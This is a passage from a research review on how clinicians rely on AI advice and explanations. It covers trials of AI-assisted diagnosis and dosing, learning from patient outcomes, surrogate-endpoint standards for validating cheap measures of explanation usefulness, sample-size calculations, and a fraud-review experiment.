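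Clinicians may value a program for its speed even if it does not improve their diagnoses. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 physicians diagnosed complex rheumatology cases. Those with an AI program took 94 seconds per case, while those with ordinary search tools took 206 seconds. Final accuracy was about the same, at 33.3% with the program and 35.0% with the search tools. Physicians with the program still rated both the quality and the timeliness of their support higher. On a busy shift, that preference could lead clinicians to use a program often without making better decisions.

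### Colleagues, accountability and the patient

Most laboratory participants decide alone. Sivaraman and colleagues observed six intensive-care teams in four hospitals on their morning rounds, where team members made decisions together. Each team had 4 to 10 members, including a senior doctor, trainees, nurses and a pharmacist, and typically reviewed 5 to 10 patients in two hours. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and proposed a plan. The group then discussed the plan, and a senior clinician approved it.

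A trainee who had accepted a wrong AI suggestion would have to present it to colleagues who knew the patient, and one of them might object. This check protects patients more if the colleagues judge the advice independently. If a trainee and a senior doctor each missed 17% of unsafe advice, both would miss only about 3% if their errors were unrelated, but could miss nearly 17% if the same persuasive explanation misled them both. Either effect is plausible, but neither was measured because the teams were not using AI on these rounds.

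Festor and colleagues did measure how often physicians wanted a second opinion. Physicians asked for one in 40% of trials before seeing the AI's recommendation, 57% after seeing an unsafe recommendation, and 36% after seeing a safe one, which was not significantly lower than before. Junior physicians asked more often than senior physicians (70% against 28%). The researchers count 92% of unsafe advice as rejected, but that figure includes requests for a second opinion as well as cases in which physicians stopped the AI themselves.

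That figure assumes that a senior colleague would have rejected the advice, but no such colleague took part. The requests also do not show that physicians sensed a problem. The percentages imply that physicians stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and asked for a second opinion on about 7 of the other 13. That rate of 54% is close to the 57% for all unsafe advice, so physicians who missed the danger were no more likely than others to ask. However, the researchers found that physicians whose doses shifted most after unsafe advice tended to be among those who asked for help.

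Colleagues can also push a clinician to accept wrong advice. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. Such pressure can therefore work, but two people are too few to estimate how often. A trainee might find it harder to resist a consultant than a nurse following a script.

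Clinicians are also responsible for what happens to their patients, while participants in an experiment usually risk nothing by being wrong. In Wu and colleagues' interviews, staff who prescribe treatment were the most likely to raise concerns about liability and about who has authority over a decision. Interviewees also said they could not justify acting on a prediction without knowing how the program had reached it.

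The interviews suggest that explanations could also help clinicians defend their decisions. A doctor might accept wrong advice because it comes with reasons that would look sound in the patient's notes, or reject correct advice because it comes with none. Fear of blame could also make a doctor check the advice more carefully. These effects are only plausible, because the interviews recorded concerns rather than decisions.

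Patients influence decisions too. For example, a program might correctly suggest cancer and the doctor might agree, but the patient might refuse a biopsy. A researcher who looked only at the final diagnosis in the record could then mistake the missing cancer diagnosis for under-reliance. Experiments avoid this problem by leaving the patient out, but they also leave out conversations with the patient that might make a doctor reconsider.

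### Learning from outcomes

Over months of using a program, clinicians find out what happened to some of their patients. They could use these outcomes to learn when the program tends to be wrong and adjust their reliance, whatever its explanations look like. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn this way. They used an invented disease and an AI that classified patients by how well they would respond to a drug, so the task concerned treatment rather than diagnosis.

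The 223 physicians, divided between two experiments, each saw 60 fictitious patients. The AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Recovery did not depend on the labels. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

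| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Physicians gave the drug: highly sensitive label | 89% | 78% |
| Physicians gave the drug: less sensitive label | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness: highly sensitive label | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness: less sensitive label | 51.0 | 47.2 |
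| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug much more often to patients labeled highly sensitive. In the first experiment, this denied a useful drug to many patients with the other label. In the second, physicians believed the labels and rated a useless drug as moderately effective. Lay people had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the experiments.

Wrong labels can appear correct when physicians follow them. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 with the other label. About 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second, only because more of the first group received the drug. A physician who compared only the number of recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. Comparing recovery rates among the treated patients in each group would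 have revealed the error.

In the second experiment, the two groups recovered equally often, so total recoveries did not support the labels. But physicians gave the drug to about twice as many patients labeled highly sensitive, and so saw roughly 16 recoveries after treatment in that group, compared with 8 in the other. Physicians who gave more doses to the less sensitive group tended to rate the drug as more effective for that group (correlation of 0.57).

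In the first experiment, the researchers asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither answer was significantly related to how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. A questionnaire would therefore have been little help in finding the physicians who most needed to learn that the labels were wrong.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no symptoms or test results to consider, and weren't told whether the AI had been tested. Doctors also learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. But deference explains the physicians' treatment decisions better than it explains their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

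The experiments lasted one sitting, so they do not show what happens over months. Feedback in clinics is often slower and less complete. If a doctor follows a program's advice that a mole is harmless and sends the patient home, any evidence of a mistake may take years to appear, and another hospital may find it. But months of work also bring many more cases, and colleagues can warn each other about a program's weaknesses. Physicians might therefore learn less or more than they did in these experiments.

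How much clinicians can learn also depends on the kind of errors a program makes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, the wrong advice always concerned tissue samples with the same proportion of dark cells. The X-ray models that Jabbour and colleagues built also had consistent biases, such as linking heart failure with being overweight. A clinician who worked with such a model for months might recognise its bias, but someone who sees three of its errors in a web survey has little chance to.

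Hospitals can also teach staff about an AI program's errors before they start using it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI. Reliance at a hospital that gives such warnings might therefore differ from reliance in an experiment that does not, even if both use the same program and explanations.

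## What a measure must show before it can stand in for clinical reliance

Medical researchers have a standard for deciding when an easy measurement can replace the outcome they care about. A trial may need years and thousands of patients to show that a drug prevents strokes, but only a couple of months to show that it lowers blood pressure, so researchers often use blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define a surrogate endpoint as a measurement that replaces the outcome of interest in a trial and should predict the treatment's effect on that outcome. In research on AI explanations, ratings, proxy tasks and computed scores similarly replace observations of clinicians' decisions.

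The literature on surrogate endpoints concerns treatments, so its standard applies to explanations only by analogy. But the central question in both fields is whether a change that improves the surrogate measure will also improve the outcome.

### Correlates that mislead

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, give two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture its effect on the outcome. The second requirement is harder to meet. For example, tumour shrinkage correlates with survival among cancer patients, since those whose tumours shrink during treatment live longer than those whose tumours do not. But DeMets and colleagues cite a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, in which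 the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89).

A classic failure of a stand-in measure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats, and doctors gave drugs that suppress these beats to hundreds of thousands of patients a year. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), nobody knew whether this treatment reduced the risk. CAST first checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Extra beats did predict sudden death,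 but suppressing them with these drugs made patients more likely to die.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even a perfect correlation within each treatment group can point to the wrong treatment. The earlier example of three radiologists has the same structure. With either design, a radiologist who rated the explanation one point higher relied on the program appropriately in two more cases, but a rating of 4 went with 13 appropriate decisions out of 20 for the heat map and 18 out of 20 for the similar cases. The ratings therefore fail the Prentice criterion, which requires people with the same surrogate score to have the same pattern of outcomes whichever treatment they received. A measure that meets this criterion avoids the problem.

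### Evidence across treatments

Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, describe three levels of evidence for a surrogate. Each has a plausible equivalent for explanations:

| Level of evidence | For a treatment | For an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Biology suggests a link between the surrogate and the outcome | There is a plausible reason why the measure should be linked to reliance |
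| Intermediate | Patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes | Clinicians with higher scores rely on the AI more appropriately |
| Strongest | Across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more | Across designs, explanations that raise the score more also improve reliance more |

German and European guidance treats a correlation of at least 0.85 between treatments' effects on a surrogate and their effects on the final outcome as high, although agencies have not agreed on a minimum. The rate at which a patient's kidneys lose their filtering capacity easily meets this threshold. In data from 66 trials, treatments' effects on this rate accounted for 97% of the variation in their effects on serious kidney outcomes. No measure of explanation usefulness appears to have comparable evidence. Most surrogates behind FDA drug approvals also lacked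 high-level evidence, according to studies cited by Bujkiewicz, Ciani and Heeg (2026).

A surrogate that works for one kind of treatment may fail for another. Taylor and colleagues note that lower LDL cholesterol predicts fewer deaths from heart disease with statins, but seems less predictive with fibrates, another class of cholesterol drug. By analogy, a questionnaire that identified the best heat map might not identify the best written rationale, because writing can persuade people in ways a heat map cannot. Even a measure that predicted reliance in the laboratory would still need testing in practice, because laboratory reliance is itself a surrogate for clinicians' reliance on AI advice in practice.

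### A study that could validate a measure

Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, describe an experiment sketched by participants in a research seminar that has many of the necessary parts. Nurses would decide which of ten patients should get the only free intensive-care bed, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group would see only the ranking, and two others would each see it with a different kind of explanation. The AI would be right in 80% of the decisions. The researchers would record over-reliance and under-reliance, ask about trust and helpfulness, and perhaps have the nurses predict the AI's ranking for new cases.

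A validation study would need to compare more than two kinds of explanation, because with only two, a rating could easily favour the better one by chance. The study would work best if the same clinicians used every kind, as well as advice without an explanation, so that researchers could compare each clinician's behaviour across conditions instead of comparing different people. Researchers would have to randomise the order of the conditions, since practice or fatigue could otherwise look like an effect of the later ones, and rotate the cases so that no condition always came with the easy ones.

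Clinicians would need to see enough correct and incorrect advice with each design for a study to detect both under-reliance and over-reliance. Researchers should report the two separately so that a hospital can recalculate the overall benefit for a program that errs less often.

The condition without an explanation matters because the best-rated design may still be worse than no explanation. Researchers cannot collect ratings of an explanation or compute its faithfulness in that condition, so they could use these measures only to compare explanation designs. They can measure trust, confidence and the ability to predict the AI's answers in every condition.

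Researchers should also collect the quick measure the way a developer would. A developer might show clinicians a few examples and ask for ratings before anyone has made decisions with the program. Ratings that clinicians give after 40 decisions could match their behaviour better because they remember what they did, so that match would not validate the developer's quicker method.

### How many clinicians and designs

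To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r across clinicians, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs approximately this many people:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 clinicians, detecting one of 0.3 requires about 85, and detecting one of 0.2 requires about 194. The dosing experiment that compared usefulness ratings with prescriptions had 86 doctors, and the ultrasound experiment had ten participants.

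Even if a study detected a correlation of 0.3 between a measure and appropriate reliance, the measure would be too weak to select individual clinicians for training. If scores and reliance were normally distributed, about 60% of clinicians with above-average scores would also show above-average appropriate reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The number of cases per clinician matters too. Suppose clinicians follow 30% of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between them, and a rating correlates at 0.4 with their true rates. If each clinician receives ten wrong suggestions, chance variation in their answers reduces the expected correlation to about 0.30. With two each, it falls to about 0.18, and detecting it would take around 250 clinicians.

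Recruiting more clinicians does not solve the problem of comparing designs. It makes the average for each design more precise, but each design still contributes only one point to the correlation:

| Number of designs | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

A study of four designs would usually fail to detect even a true correlation of 0.85. A statistically significant correlation also would not show that a measure meets the 0.85 benchmark. For example, if ten designs gave an observed correlation of 0.85, the 95% interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.96.

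Few clinicians would agree to work with 20 designs, so researchers would probably have to pool studies, as the kidney researchers did. Within each study, they should compare every design with advice alone, so that differences between studies in their cases or clinicians do not look like effects of the explanations. Manyara and colleagues suggest that researchers who use a surrogate in a trial consider also recording the real outcome, which lets later researchers test the surrogate. Researchers who study explanations could record decisions whenever they collect ratings.

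Pooling also requires different teams to use the same measures. One speaker at the seminar described by Stumpf and colleagues had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations. If researchers tested 250 measures that were all unrelated to reliance, about 12 would reach p < 0.05 by chance. They would need to choose a measure in advance or confirm any promising result in new studies.

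### Whether an explanation could help at all

Researchers can partly assess an explanation's potential before testing it on anyone. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by the most it could improve a stated decision. The researcher specifies the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, the probability of that fact, and a score for each result.

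Their medical example is whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing no biopsy scores a fixed value in between, such as 0.5. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have the disease. Someone who knew only this would do best by performing no biopsies, which would score 50 points, while performing 100 would score 30. Now suppose perfect use of the patients' records and X-rays would pick out 25 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. Performing biopsies on those 25 would score 20 points and leaving the other 75 alone would score 37.5, for a total of 57.5.

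Guo and colleagues call the 7.5-point difference the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most anyone could gain by using the patients' information perfectly instead of ignoring it. But doctors already use much of that information. If doctors who see the AI's advice without an explanation pick out 25 patients, 18 of whom have the disease, they score 55.5. An explanation that helps them use the same information better can then add at most 2 points.

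This ceiling depends on the decision, not the explanation, so it is the same for a heat map, a written rationale or a random pattern of colours. An explanation computed from the patient's data and the AI's output contains only information that an ideal decision-maker could extract from those inputs directly. It can help real doctors, who are not ideal, only by making that information easier to find or use.

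Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate the theoretic value for a biopsy decision at about 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of the score available without any patient information. They also calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from each explanation alone, and found that example cases were more informative than SHAP or LIME. They caution that such a ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice. The human decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so the example does not show how doctors would respond.

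Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value, and real explanations raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. Randomly highlighted words raised it by 7 points, so much of the benefit may not have come from the explanations' content. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to people's own judgements, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this result, but they applied it after the result was known.

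The method can identify decisions where explanations could help only a little, which could spare researchers a large experiment. It cannot predict whether clinicians will notice that a heat map highlights bone, or whether a fluent rationale will persuade them to accept a wrong diagnosis. Its estimate of the most an explanation could help also depends on how bad a missed disease is judged to be compared with an unnecessary biopsy, and may be too low if doctors learn things at the bedside that the data omit. Guo and colleagues suggest testing a range of scoring rules and using doctors' own decisions as evidence of what else they know.

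### A more realistic test of fraud reviewers

Even with real experts, a test's results can depend on how closely it resembles their job. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) studied three professional analysts who reviewed online orders for fraud using an AI's risk score. A 2021 experiment with the same analysts had reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But half the orders in that experiment were fraudulent, all errors counted equally, and the analysts could only approve or decline.

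Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague. They also measured lost revenue. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counted as a $300 loss, to reflect long-term harm to the merchant, and declining a genuine one counted as an $80 loss. They added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. Analysts reviewed 500 orders in each condition.

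| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and AI score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| TreeSHAP explanation added | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| TreeInterpreter explanation added | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| LIME explanation added | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
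| Random explanation added | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Irrelevant explanation added | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

None of the real explanations significantly changed lost revenue or accuracy compared with the AI score alone, and two of them slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per order. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy and the highest losses, because they declined fewer genuine orders but missed more fraud. Those differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate how ranking designs by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by cost.

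The analysts' confidence would have misled a developer, because the real explanations did not lead to better decisions. The analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. When the explanations were fake, they were less confident than with real ones and rated the quality of the information much lower.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which change removed the earlier benefit. Only three analysts took part, and they saw the conditions in a fixed sequence, with the fake explanations last. Although the experiment studied fraud review, the changes have close parallels in medicine. Passing a doubtful order to someone else resembles asking for a second opinion, and a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan.

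### What cheap measures are good for

Laboratory measures are still useful when they don't need to predict reliance. DeMets and colleagues accept unvalidated endpoints as supporting evidence in large trials, and as the main outcome in early trials that test whether a treatment has its intended biological effect. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* is stricter and warns against basing conclusions, even in preliminary trials, on a measure validated only by a high correlation. The two positions are compatible if researchers use the measure to learn what an intervention does without relying on it to decide whether the intervention works.

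Laboratory measures can be used to screen out poor designs. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking that an explanation accurately reflects the model, and that similar cases get similar explanations, before testing it on people. These checks don't take up clinicians' time. Developers should use them to reject designs with identifiable faults, not to keep only the top scorers. If a score is unrelated to reliance, keeping the top two of four designs has a 50% chance of discarding the best one.

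Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the fraud experiment, also favour inexpensive tests to narrow the choice of designs. They train a separate model to make the decision from the information a person would see, including the explanation. If the explanation does not make this model more accurate, it may contain little useful information. The method's results on the fraud data agreed with the analysts' disappointing results. Chen and Talwalkar say the method should not replace experiments with people, because the model does not imitate how people decide. The method could wrongly reject an explanation that helps doctors find something in the case that the model can already find without it.

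Interviews and questionnaires can reveal confusing displays before a developer pays for a larger experiment. For example, interviews with only five neurosurgeons revealed the main weakness of the heat maps. Fixing such problems does not guarantee better decisions, but clinicians are unlikely to benefit from a display they cannot understand.

Cheap measures can also help explain why a design failed, which decisions alone rarely reveal:

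| Possible reason for failure | How to detect it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation misrepresents the model | Faithfulness test | The explanation method |
| Clinicians do not look at it | Eye tracking or usage records | When and where it appears |
| Clinicians misunderstand it | Prediction task or interviews | The display or the training |
| It looks just as convincing when the advice is wrong | Separate expert grades for right and wrong advice | What the explanation contains |

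In the University of Michigan experiment, the diagnoses could not show why clinicians followed the biased models. The clinicians may have overlooked the colours on the heat maps, misread them, or noticed the problem and deferred to the model anyway. Eye tracking and a short interview might have distinguished between these possibilities. Clinicians who overlooked the colours might need a more prominent display, while those who misread them might need training.
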